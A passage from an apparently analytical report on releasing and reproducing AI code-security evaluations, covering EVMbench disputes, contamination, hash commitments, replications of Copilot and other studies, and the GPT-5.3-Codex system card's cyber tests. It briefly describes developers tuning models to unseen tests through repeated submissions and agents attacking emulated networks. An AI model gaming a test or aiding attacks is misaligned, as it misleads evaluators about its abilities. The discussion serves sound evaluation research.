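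OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in finding fault with a rival's benchmark. That matters less than usual here, because the contracts are public and each of the four arguments depends on a few lines of code that any Solidity programmer can read. If OpenAI had kept the tasks private, readers would have had to decide which company to believe.

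Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly to the audit. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, but that doesn't amount to a reply, since the audit disputed four and the two counts may describe different versions. OpenZeppelin recommends that benchmarks have a defined process for reviewing disputed entries, which would let readers look up what the maintainers had decided about each of the four.

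### Contamination

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published test tasks or their answers. A model trained on this material may reproduce an answer instead of working it out, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on new code.

EVMbench already had this problem when it was released. Its vulnerabilities come mainly from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. According to OpenZeppelin, the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025, so those models were probably trained on many of the original reports. EVMbench turns off web access during the test, which stops an agent from looking up a report but can't remove what the model has already learned. It also includes a canary string in some of its files, a unique piece of text that lets developers find documents containing it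 and leave them out of future training. The string helps only if developers check for it, and it can't be used to filter out the original audit reports, which don't contain it.

OpenZeppelin's argument rests on dates, which show that the models could have learned the answers, but not that they did. OpenZeppelin itself says that exposure doesn't necessarily let a model identify a flaw at once. A direct test would compare a model's scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff, using tasks of similar difficulty.

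OpenZeppelin's researchers examined only audits dated after August 2025, so the four invalid entries come from the part of the dataset with the least risk of contamination. An evaluator who keeps only recent tasks to avoid contamination may therefore end up with reports that fewer people have had time to dispute. The researchers didn't review the older entries, so we can't tell whether those are more accurate.

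Pathak and colleagues tried to limit contamination by rewriting their borrowed tasks as descriptions that don't depend on a programming language. In the median task, only 0.7% of five-word sequences also appear in the source, and this overlap is below 10% for 78% of tasks. This makes it hard for a model to recognise a task by its wording, although it could still recognise the underlying problem. They acknowledge this and treat contamination as an open limitation. They have also published the tests, so later models could train on those too.

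Contamination could lower a security score as well as raise it. SecurityEval publishes an example of insecure code with each prompt. A model that learned these pairs in training might reproduce the insecure code and score worse than it would on unfamiliar tasks. In either case, the score would no longer measure how securely the model writes code for tasks it hasn't seen.

### Help to attackers

Security tests contain attacks that people could reuse. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark could be misused in this way, and say they reduced the risk by framing the tests around secure behaviour rather than instructions for exploitation. The framing probably makes little difference, because an attacker can copy an input without reading the text around it. But the risk is small anyway, because paths such as `../../etc/passwd` already appear in standard introductions to web security.

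The objection is stronger when a release contains something that attackers would otherwise have to develop. Examples include a working exploit for software that people still use and a harness that makes a model much better at breaking into networks, since the harness will do the same outside the test. Saved outputs can also be dangerous, because if a test gets a model to produce malware, the record of the test contains that malware.

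When the published details were already public, it is hard to say how much collecting them in one place helps an attacker. EVMbench draws mostly on public audits, so an attacker could have found the same flaws there with more effort. Pathak and colleagues mention the danger in a few sentences but don't estimate it. A team that withholds its materials for this reason should at least say what an attacker would gain from them.

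Contamination and misuse require different precautions. A multiple-choice question about safe programming does not help attackers, but it loses its value once a model has memorised the answer. The transcript of a successful attack on a hospital's software would be dangerous even if no developer ever trained a model on it. Evaluators can therefore decide item by item what to release. In a malware test, for instance, they might publish the prompts, the scoring code and the verdicts, but withhold the generated programs. Outsiders could then check the statistics but not the verdicts.

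### Options between full release and secrecy

The most familiar compromise is to publish some tasks as examples and keep the others private. This works best if the team writes all the tasks first and then splits them at random. Outsiders can then check the public tasks for errors and get an idea of the average quality of the private ones. They can also look for contamination by comparing scores on the two sets. If older models score about the same on both, but a new model does much better on the public set, it has probably trained on the public tasks. But with 100 tasks in each set, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so this comparison reveals only severe contamination.

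Readers still have to trust that the team made the split at random and that nobody leaked the private half. Testing a closed model also means sending each private prompt to its developer's servers. The developer could then train on the tasks, unless it has a data policy against doing so and follows it. Keeping the answers and security tests on the evaluator's machine reduces the damage, because the developer sees only the questions.

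A team can also release everything later, for example after it has tested a group of models or after maintainers have fixed the vulnerabilities in the tasks. Models trained before the release can't have learned the tasks from it. After the release, outsiders can examine the tasks and, if the team saved the models' outputs, repeat the scoring. Until then, readers have to trust the team's account. Each release also uses up a set of tasks, so the team has to keep writing new ones and show that they are about as hard as the old ones.

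When the materials are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can set criteria for access and let vetted researchers inspect or rerun the test once they agree to rules about storage and disclosure. AISI did something like this when it shared transcripts of its agents' attacks on real organisations with METR. The reviewers can confirm that the files exist and support the published claims. Everyone else has to trust the competence and independence of reviewers whom the evaluator usually chooses. The reviewers' conclusions are more credible if the agreement lets them publish criticism without the evaluator's approval. But unsolicited checks like OpenZeppelin's become unlikely, because a competitor would have to apply to the company whose work it wanted to criticise.

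### Committing to a hidden test set

A team that keeps its tests private could quietly change them after seeing the results, for instance by dropping the tasks on which its own model did badly. A cryptographic hash lets outsiders detect this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The procedure is as follows:

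1. The team packs the tasks, the security tests and the scoring script into one archive, T.
2. It generates a long random string, r, joins it to the archive and computes the hash c = H(r ‖ T), where ‖ means joining the two. Without r, somebody who could guess the contents of a short test could confirm the guess by hashing it.
3. It publishes c somewhere that records the date independently, then runs the test and reports the results.
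4. When it is ready to release the test, it publishes r and T. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with c.

If the strings match, the archive existed in exactly this form when the team published c. The team has to keep the original archive because repacking the same files can change details such as timestamps, which would change the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show whether the tasks are good. The four invalid entries in EVMbench would have passed this check. It also doesn't show that the team ran these tests on the model it named, or that the developer hadn't seen them beforehand. A dishonest team could commit to ten test sets and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. To guard against that, a team can announce all its commitments in one place, say which models it will test, and report every result. If the team never publishes T, outsiders can't check anything.

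Hashing each task separately, with its own random string, lets the team reveal one task while keeping the others hidden. If a developer disputes a verdict, the team can reveal the task behind it and prove that it belonged to the original set.

The same method can lock in a study's claims as well as its data. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They chose their methods on one part of the data, wrote down their claims, and only then looked at the results on a frozen test set, which they used once. Before looking at the results, a team that works this way can publish a hash of the test set and the list of claims. Readers could then confirm that neither had changed since then, although they would still have to trust that nobody had looked at the results earlier.

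### Running private tests on a third party's machine

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't want to show its tests to the developer, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. They can agree on a third party that both trust:

1. The evaluator sends the third party an encrypted copy of the tests and publishes a hash of them.
2. The developer installs the model on the third party's machine, which has no connection to the internet.
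3. The third party runs the tests and sends back the scores, but neither the tests nor the model.
4. It publishes a signed statement with the hash of the tests, an identifier for the model and the scores.

In the statement, the third party attests that this model got these scores on these tests. Unlike a hash alone, the statement links the tests to an actual run. Readers have to trust that the operator is honest, that its machine is secure and that the developer installed the same model that customers use. If the developer allows access to the model only through its own servers, the prompts leave the operator's machine and the developer can read them, so most of the protection is lost.

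Developers can also learn a little about the tests from their scores. A developer that submitted a hundred slightly different models would learn which changes raised the score, and could tune its model to a test it had never seen. The third party should therefore limit the number of submissions and report how many each developer made.

### What benchmark authors have chosen

Several security benchmarks have been released openly. SecurityEval's public release includes its prompts, examples of insecure code, the models' programs and the verdicts. EVMbench's dataset was released with a canary string, and Pathak and colleagues released rewritten tasks with the full record of results. SECODEPLT, which has more than 5,900 samples in Python, C/C++ and Java across 44 risk categories, provides its code on GitHub and its data on Hugging Face.

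Public release seems clearly right for SecurityEval and DualGauge. Their tasks concern well-known weaknesses, so release gives attackers very little. It also lets outsiders correct the errors that any set of several hundred tasks will contain. Contamination will make the scores of later models less reliable, but the maintainers can add a private set of new tasks for those models and leave the public set unchanged.

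The choice is harder for EVMbench, whose results people use to judge how dangerous or useful an agent would be on contracts it has never seen. OpenZeppelin recommends testing on undisclosed vulnerabilities, or at least on ones disclosed after the model's training data ends. Undisclosed vulnerabilities can't go into a public dataset until the contracts' owners have fixed them. The evaluators could publish a hash of such a set before testing, let independent auditors confirm that every exploit works, and release the tasks after the repairs. Readers would have to wait for the evidence, but they could eventually check the kinds of details that OpenZeppelin found wrong in the public set.

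## What happened when published studies were run again

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer version of Copilot on 29 of the 54 scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had used two years earlier. The scenarios it reused covered 12 weaknesses in Python. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Both figures are out of date, since they describe Copilot as it was in 2021 and 2023, but the comparison still illustrates how hard it is to explain why a score changed.

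### Copilot in 2021 and 2023

The replication's main results table gives the counts behind these rates as 209 of 572 suggestions in the original study and 112 of 411 in the replication. The introduction instead gives a fall from 35.35% to 25.06%. The 25.06% is 112 divided by 447, the number of suggestions given in the discussion. The 35.35% doesn't match any total in the paper (the discussion puts the original total at 550, which would give 38%). The table's counts are the ones to use because they add up.

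The nine-point fall may not be due to improvements in Copilot, because much of the method changed as well. Majdinasab and colleagues couldn't determine which version of Copilot Pearce and colleagues had used, and they ran CodeQL 2.12.4 instead of 2.5.7. The original team's own CodeQL queries for hard-coded passwords and for unpacking archives no longer worked in the newer version, so the replication used other queries for the same weaknesses. Copilot also ignored the setting for the number of suggestions and returned a random number each time, so Majdinasab and colleagues prompted it repeatedly and collected up to 55 per scenario, where Pearce and colleagues had aimed for 25.

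The replication was also stricter about duplicates. Pearce and colleagues compared sequences of tokens, so two copies of a program with different variable names counted as two suggestions. Majdinasab and colleagues compared the programs' structure and ignored names, so those copies counted as one. Suppose Copilot makes ten suggestions, of which six are the same insecure program with different names and four are distinct secure programs. The original method counts six of ten suggestions as insecure (60%), while the replication's method counts one of five (20%). In the real data, the stricter method could have raised or lowered the rate, but its effect was substantial. In one scenario, the original study had 25 valid suggestions and the replication had one.

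Grouping the published counts by how the two teams reached their verdicts shows where the fall comes from:

| Verdict reached by | Scenarios | Vulnerable in the original | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, queries not replaced | 13 | 81 of 263 (30.8%) | 74 of 216 (34.3%) |
| CodeQL, queries replaced | 4 | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 0 of 53 (0%) |
| Human reviewers | 12 | 108 of 236 (45.8%) | 38 of 142 (26.8%) |

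Where the queries stayed the same, the rate rose slightly. The whole fall is in the scenarios where the queries or the reviewers changed.

The results for the replaced queries have two plausible explanations. In February 2023 GitHub announced a filter for insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions, including hard-coded credentials and unsafe file paths, so Copilot may well have improved. The new queries may also miss programs that the custom ones caught.

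The human verdicts have a similar problem. In the three scenarios about storing passwords, the number of programs that reviewers failed fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Majdinasab and colleagues describe the flaw in these scenarios as a weak hash (a hash is the scrambled form in which a website stores a password), but they say their reviewers ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm. If the original reviewers failed programs for weak hashes, much of the fall reflects a change in the marking, though probably not all of it, because the replication also found that Copilot's top suggestions now used more secure hashing.

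Without the password-storage scenarios and the four with replaced queries, the rate is 34.0% in the original and 34.9% in the replication, so the improvement disappears. This result depends on how we weight the scenarios. One scenario supplied 10 suggestions in the original and 32 in the replication, so it counts for much more in the replication's total. If we weight the same 22 scenarios equally, the rate falls from 36.0% to 26.9%.

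Copilot's first suggestion was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in the original study and in 5 in the replication. Nine scenarios improved on this measure and three got worse, but five of the nine are among those with replaced queries or password hashes, and excluding those five leaves four that improved and three that got worse.

Results for single scenarios are more informative than these averages. For a task that unsubscribes a user from a mailing list, CodeQL found SQL injection in 8 of 12 suggestions originally and in none of 16 in the replication. For a task that reads YAML from a web request, it flagged 5 of 19 suggestions originally and 17 of 22 in the replication. Changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance. A newer version of CodeQL could explain them, since it might recognise more dangerous calls or raise fewer false alarms.

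Pearce and colleagues had archived Copilot's suggestions, so Majdinasab and colleagues could have run the newer CodeQL on the old programs and asked their own reviewers to mark a sample of them. Because the programs were the same, any difference from the original verdicts would have come from the newer CodeQL or the new reviewers. Majdinasab and colleagues did check that their two reviewers agreed with each other, which they did on 18 of 20 programs, but did not compare them with the original reviewers. Their replication is good evidence that Copilot still suggested insecure code in 2023, but weak evidence about how much it had improved.

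### Angermeir and colleagues' attempt at 18 studies

The Copilot replication did produce results. To find out how often that is possible, Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 papers that report experiments with language models. They took 78 from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering, and seven from a conference on automated software engineering, chosen because they had ACM badges. Most of these software-engineering studies are not about safety, but they share the features that make evaluations of generated code hard to repeat, above all the dependence on commercial models.

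The number of usable studies shrank quickly:

- 85 papers reported experiments with language models.
- 69 of them used OpenAI's models, which the team chose so that it could run everything in one set-up.
- 18 of the 69 seemed at first inspection to have complete, executable materials.
- 5 of the 18 turned out to be complete enough to run.

None of the five fully reproduced. Two did so in part and three did not.

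One researcher put each study's code into a container and added any missing packages in suitable versions. A second researcher reviewed every modification. The team's software downloads the original files on demand and applies the modifications where others can see them. The team ran each experiment 30 times, unless the cost reached $500 first. Only one study came near that limit, at about $30 a run, and the team stopped it after 15 runs. The other four cost between $30 and $40 each for all 30 runs.

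Angermeir and colleagues used a Bayesian bootstrap to compare an original figure with the reruns. This method gives every observed score a random weight, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the scores, repeating some and leaving out others. In each round, the software finds the scores with 2.5% and 97.5% of the total weight below them. Averaging each of these two scores over 10,000 rounds gives a range that should contain about 95% of single reruns. If the published figure lies inside the range, the team counts it as likely to be reproducible.

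| Subject of the study | Example from the original | Range of the reruns | Figures that reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 79.9% correct from Python | 45.6% to 55.3% | Neither of 2 |
| Summarising code | Score of 19.99 for PHP | 16.6 to 17.0 | None |
| Writing regular expressions | 11.8 for equivalence to the reference answer | 7.5 to 9.2 | 5 of 26 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ | 75.2% precision | 53.1% to 81.5% | About two-thirds |
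| Parsing log files | 0.881 on Mac logs | 0.896 to 0.902 | 25 of 32 |

The last two rows show a weakness of this test. The vulnerability detector's precision varied so much between runs that almost any plausible figure would have passed. The log parser was so stable that a difference of 0.015 counts as a failure, although it hardly matters in practice and the reruns did better than the original. We can use the range from reruns to judge whether chance could explain a difference, but not whether the difference is big enough to matter. The ACM definition requires agreement "with stated precision", and it would be better to state that precision before running anything.

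The best rerun of the translation study translated 56% of the Python programs correctly, compared with 79.9% in the paper. Chance can't explain the difference, but several other things could. The paper specified only "GPT-4", so the team doing the rerun had to choose a snapshot, and it also had to build the environment for five programming languages itself. As with Copilot, the cause of the change remains unknown.

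In the summarisation study, the conclusion changed as well as the scores. The original researchers proposed adding extra information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly for Java, but for Python and PHP the summaries were worse than the baseline's. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer version of GPT-3.5 needs different prompts.

Two of the five studies, the vulnerability detector and the study of regular expressions (patterns for matching text), concern security. Some regular expressions take so long on a chosen input that an attacker can use them to stall a server, and the original researchers measured how often the models wrote such patterns. Four of the five figures that reproduced in the regular expression study were these security measures. That is mildly encouraging, but the released materials lacked the evaluation code, so the team had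 to reconstruct it from the documentation. Neither study tests whether a model will help an attacker or cause damage as an agent, so we have no comparable reproduction rate for evaluations of that kind.

### Why most of the studies would not run

Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided files too incomplete to recover. Eight didn't even say which model they had used, beyond terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 that had looked complete, the team recorded these problems, often several in one study:

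| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files, such as scripts or imported modules | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting package versions | 6 |
| Faults in the code, such as unassigned variables and fixed file paths | 5 |
| Models no longer available | 5 |
| Missing or incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Materials that couldn't be executed | 2 |
| No error handling in long experiments | 2 |
| An outside service that had changed | 1 |

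Only one of these problems, the provider withdrawing a model, is specific to commercial language models. The others have troubled software research for decades, and the original researchers could have avoided most of them by running their own package once on a clean machine. Missing files are therefore a much greater obstacle to reproduction than the randomness of language models, which gets most of the attention.

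The 64 studies that wouldn't run may still have had correct results. The original researchers could have supplied some of the missing scripts if asked, but Angermeir and colleagues deliberately didn't contact them because their help might have biased the reruns. The team measured how far an outsider can get with the published materials alone. That is the relevant question for a safety claim, since the people relying on it often can't ask the original team.

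ACM badges didn't help predict the outcome. A "reusable" badge means that reviewers found the materials complete, documented and executable. About a year after the conferences, half of the 16 papers with this badge didn't meet its requirements: four had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work and one lacked sufficient instructions. (Elsewhere the paper's counts add up to 15 such badges.) Most of the materials hadn't changed since 2024, which suggests that the reviewers had missed some of the faults, though a withdrawn model can also break a package that worked when reviewers checked it.

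Only five studies ran, which is too few to identify a reliable predictor of success. One of the three with a reusable badge partly reproduced, as did one of the two without that badge.

### A review of 640 papers

A larger survey points the same way. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They looked for "reproducibility smells", their term for signs that another team would struggle to repeat the work, and sorted them into seven categories:

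- Code and execution: no code, a dead link, or a package without the script that starts the experiment.
- Data: datasets that are private, have no version number or lack instructions for preparing them.
- Documentation: vague or scattered instructions.
- Environment and tooling: unstated software versions or hardware.
- Versioning.
- Model: undocumented prompts, missing temperature or seed settings, and closed models that change over time.
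- Access and legal problems.

Siddiq and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier one for scientific software in general. They added the model category, and they dropped the human factors category because they couldn't judge human factors from a paper and its files.

They found persistent gaps in available materials, environment descriptions, versioning and clear documentation, with modest improvement in recent years. They singled out the code-and-execution and access-and-legal categories as persistent problems. Badges often showed that materials existed but did not consistently guarantee that they would run or keep working. This agrees with what Angermeir and colleagues found by running the materials.

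The two studies measure different things, though. Siddiq and colleagues looked in each repository for the necessary scripts, settings and instructions. Angermeir and colleagues began with a similar inspection, but 13 of the 18 packages that passed it turned out to be unusable. Surveys that rely on inspection will therefore tend to overestimate how many studies another team could repeat.

Some of the improvement over time may reflect a change in where the papers came from. The 394 older papers come from an earlier literature review that searched many journals, conferences and preprints. The 246 newer ones come only from the main research tracks of three leading software-engineering conferences, where organised checks of research materials are common. A fair comparison would follow the same conferences from year to year.

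### From 12 models to 32

A later study can also test an earlier conclusion without repeating the experiment. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues used CWEval to compare successive versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They concluded that newer models had become better at programming without a matching improvement in security. The gap between working code and code that is both working and secure narrowed for the two proprietary families, but not for Llama, the only open-weight family. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a larger study using the same benchmark and reached a different conclusion about open-weight models.

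| | Cannavale and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 from 3 families | 32 from 7 families |
| Open-weight families | Llama | Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Samples per task | 10 | 100 |
| Programs | 14,280 | 380,800 |
| Main values of k | 10 | 1 and 50 |
| Reasoning | Switched off in GPT-5.2 | Used by 22 of the 32 models |

The larger study extends the first rather than rerunning it. Only GPT-4o appears in both, in different snapshots (November 2024 in the first study, May 2024 in the second). Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had covered them, so their results could not show that a figure for Llama was wrong. They could, however, test whether Llama is typical of open-weight models, and it appears not to be.

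They compared the first and newest flagship model in each family. The table gives the change in the gap in percentage points, where a negative number means that it narrowed:

| Family | Weights | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| Google | Closed | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | Open | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | Open | −5.6 | −8.5 |
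| Qwen | Open | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | Open | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Open | −3.7 | Not significant |

At k = 1, the gap narrowed significantly in all five open-weight families but not in Google's. Three of those five results would no longer be significant after a strict correction for testing seven families, though all five are in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a gap of 28 points, close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6. The share of code that both works and is secure rose in every family, so "not safer" is too strong a description even of Google's models, which gained about as much in function as in security.

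The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For Llama, Cannavale and colleagues estimated a change of −1.9 points with a p-value of 0.43, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −7 to +3 points. A narrowing of 4 or 5 points, as in Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, lies well inside that interval. They called the result "stagnation", but their data are consistent with both no change and modest improvement. They also understated the progress of the proprietary models, describing it as marginal, at about 5 points. That is roughly the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, and by GPT-5.2 the gap had narrowed by 21.6 points.

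The larger study is more precise partly because it used more samples per task. With 10 samples and k = 10, a task scores 1 if any sample passes and 0 otherwise, so one lucky program changes the score from 0 to 1. With 100 samples and k = 50, a task with one passing program scores 0.5. But both studies used the same 119 tasks, and extra samples can't make up for the limits of that set.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also raised the benchmark's token limit. For four older models, two each from Google and OpenAI, they used results from the benchmark's creators, which were produced under the original limit. Comparisons between the oldest and newest models in those two families therefore mix two token limits. This probably matters little, because the older models don't reason and the tasks are short. The team also corrected three tests. If the older models' programs weren't retested, a few may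 have been judged on slightly different tests from the newer models' programs.

Reasoning is a bigger complication. The first-stage models from Google and OpenAI answered directly, while the newest ones reason first, so some of their improvement may come from the extra computation. Cannavale and colleagues avoided this by turning reasoning off in GPT-5.2. That is better for studying whether training has improved the model, but leaving reasoning on, as the later study did, is more useful to a developer deciding what to use. DeepSeek's models ran without reasoning throughout and still narrowed the gap by 9.4 points at k = 1, so reasoning can't be the only cause of progress.

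Several findings recurred in the new model families. No family in either study closed the gap. In both studies, nearly all working code for the log-injection tasks was insecure, as was most of the code for HTTP response splitting, where line breaks in a web header let an attacker write the rest of the response. OpenAI's newest models were also worse than its earlier ones in both studies at avoiding out-of-bounds reads, a memory error in which a program reads past the end of its data. Because the studies used the same tasks, a quirk in one task could produce the same finding twice, so a different benchmark would be a stronger check.

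The studies differ on programming languages because they looked at different levels of detail. Cannavale and colleagues averaged over all weaknesses and found similar trends in all five languages. Santos de Moura and colleagues examined each weakness separately and found large differences. In tasks that check a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of working Python programs, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. Both findings can be true because a language that does badly on one weakness may do well on another.

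The larger study also tested three versions per model family, which revealed setbacks that a comparison of only the oldest and newest would miss. At k = 50, the gap widened in the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, then narrowed again in the newest ones. Cannavale and colleagues saw a similar dip in security at Llama 3.3. A developer who upgraded to one of these versions would have received less secure code than before.

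Llama's weights are public, so another team could still test directly whether it really stagnated. The team could draw 100 samples per task from the same four models and see whether the interval excludes an improvement of a few points. It could then compare its results with those of Cannavale and colleagues, who have deposited their programs, logs and scripts in a public archive. Santos de Moura and colleagues list a replication package among their contributions, but in their data statement they offer the data only on reasonable request.

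## Documenting methods in papers and system cards

Eight of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined didn't name the model used, though doing so would have taken only a few words. Much of what another team needs to reproduce a test is similarly easy to record during the test but may be impossible to recover later.

Academics describe their tests in papers, while developers mostly describe theirs in system cards, which also cover the released model's risks and safeguards. A card can contain dozens of scores from tests with different set-ups, so each score needs its own record of the methods used.

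### A minimum record for one reported number

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The number, what it is a share or average of, and which question about safety it answers |
| Snapshot | The dated version or pre-release checkpoint; for open weights, also the quantisation and the host |
| Safeguards | Which refusal training, classifiers and account limits were active, and how refusals counted |
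| Prompts | The full text, including the system prompt and any security reminder |
| Sampling | Attempts per task, temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, and the rule that turns several attempts into one score |
| Harness | The software and its version, the tools it offers, and how it handles errors |
| Environment | Container image, processor and memory limits, network access, permissions |
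| Oracle and its error rate | What decided between pass and fail, and how often it was wrong on a labelled sample |
| Exclusions | How many tasks and runs the team left out, which ones, and why |
| Uncertainty | An interval, the method behind it, and the unit of clustering |
| Cost | Money, tokens and time for one full run |
| Date | When the test ran, which may be weeks before the document came out |
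| Withheld items | What the team kept back, the reason, and who has seen it |

Scores in the same document usually share most of these entries, so a developer can write the common ones once and list only the differences.

The last row lets readers tell whether a developer left out a detail deliberately or by mistake. If a card doesn't mention the temperature, outsiders can't know which happened. An entry such as "prompts withheld because they contain working exploits; a government institute has read them" shows that the omission was deliberate, and other researchers can see whom to ask.

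### What existing guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

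Several practices in the NIST AI 800-2 draft match fields in the table. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the draft advises evaluators to document their protocol settings, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. For the uncertainty field, NIST has a separate document, AI 800-3, on generalised linear mixed models, which in many cases measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

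The researchers at Princeton University support the draft but think it gives too little weight to repeated runs, which it presents mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail the same 30% of tasks, in which case its owner can guard against them, or it might fail different tasks each time. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from a single run. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran every task five times, which is enough to reveal unstable performance but too few to catch rare harm.

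The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has also published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they state the purpose of an evaluation before running it, record every change they make to the protocol, and check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

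However, the guide mostly covers tests of capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes refusal tests, agent evaluations and tests of how a model tends to behave. The guide therefore doesn't cover requests for malicious code, damage by agents or most tests of cyber operations. It arguably doesn't cover insecure code either, since those tests measure what a model tends to write when nobody mentions security. The network says many of the guide's practices also suit agents, and refers readers to other work for the rest.

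*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for people who build benchmarks, whereas a developer writing a system card mostly reports scores on existing ones. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, proposes disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* and notes that their norms currently vary.

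The most detailed guidance for academics comes from Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. Their eight guidelines tell researchers to:

- declare what they used a language model for
- report its version, configuration and any customisation
- document the prompts and the system around the model
- publish session traces, meaning logs of what the model and its tools did
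- choose suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics
- include an open model as a baseline
- check the model's output against human judgement
- discuss limitations and what they did about them

Each guideline separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), depending on the type of study. The requirements are binding only if journals and reviewers enforce them, so Baltes and colleagues include advice for reviewers. None of the eight guidelines is specifically about safeguards or dangerous outputs, so a researcher could follow them all and still not think to mention that a provider's classifier had blocked some of the requests.

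Peer review alone doesn't ensure this kind of reporting. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz and colleagues, reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering and found at least one pitfall specific to language models in each. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls, according to Baltes and colleagues.

Siddiq and colleagues proposed a Reproducibility Maturity Model as an alternative to ACM's badges. Reviewers would grade a study in stages along several dimensions instead of awarding or refusing a badge. A study that has tidy code but doesn't name its model would then get a mixed result, which is fairer than a badge. But a grade for a whole study is of limited use to a reader relying on one number in it, and nobody has to use the maturity model unless a journal or conference adopts it.

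### The tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out which capabilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes several tests, of which three show the range of its reporting:

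- For the malicious-request test, OpenAI gave the model cybersecurity requests ranging from harmless to forbidden and measured how often its responses complied with company policy.
- CVE-Bench is a public benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.
- Cyber Range is OpenAI's own set of 15 scenarios, in which an agent has to carry out a complete attack on an emulated network.

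The marks below are our own judgement. "Absent" means that the card doesn't give the information, although OpenAI may well have it.

| Field | Malicious requests | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Partly stated: the metric, but only a summary of the policy | Stated | Stated |
| Snapshot | Partly stated: product name, no dated version | Partly stated: the same | Partly stated: the same |
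| Safeguards | Partly stated: a test of safety training, with separate tests of the monitor | Absent | Absent |
| Prompts | Partly stated: how OpenAI chose them | Partly stated: a public benchmark and the type of prompt | Partly stated: a short description of each scenario |
| Sampling | Absent | Partly stated: 3 attempts per task | Partly stated: 16 attempts per scenario |
| Harness | Partly stated: both chat and agent formats | Partly stated: a general description | Partly stated: a general description |
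| Environment | Absent | Partly stated: a sandbox, no access to source code | Partly stated: an emulated network |
| Oracle and its error rate | Absent | Partly stated: the benchmark's version, no error rate | Partly stated: two flaws, no error rate |
| Exclusions | Absent | Partly stated: six tasks, not named | Stated |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cost | Absent | Absent | Absent |
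| Date | Partly stated: the card's date | Partly stated: the same | Partly stated: the same |
| Withheld items | Partly stated: details of safeguards that could help attackers | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI reports that, when given malicious requests, GPT-5.3-Codex complied with policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.1-Thinking, and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking. The requests came from real usage and synthetic data, and none were in the training set. But OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were or whether a person or a model judged the responses, so readers can't tell whether the small difference from GPT-5.2-Thinking is real.

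OpenAI reports the capability tests in more detail. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 tasks, so the 3-point gap is about three attempts out of 102, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI nevertheless calls the result "a potential indicator for Cyber High" because it suggests greater consistency. A confidence interval beside each score would have shown how weak that evidence is.

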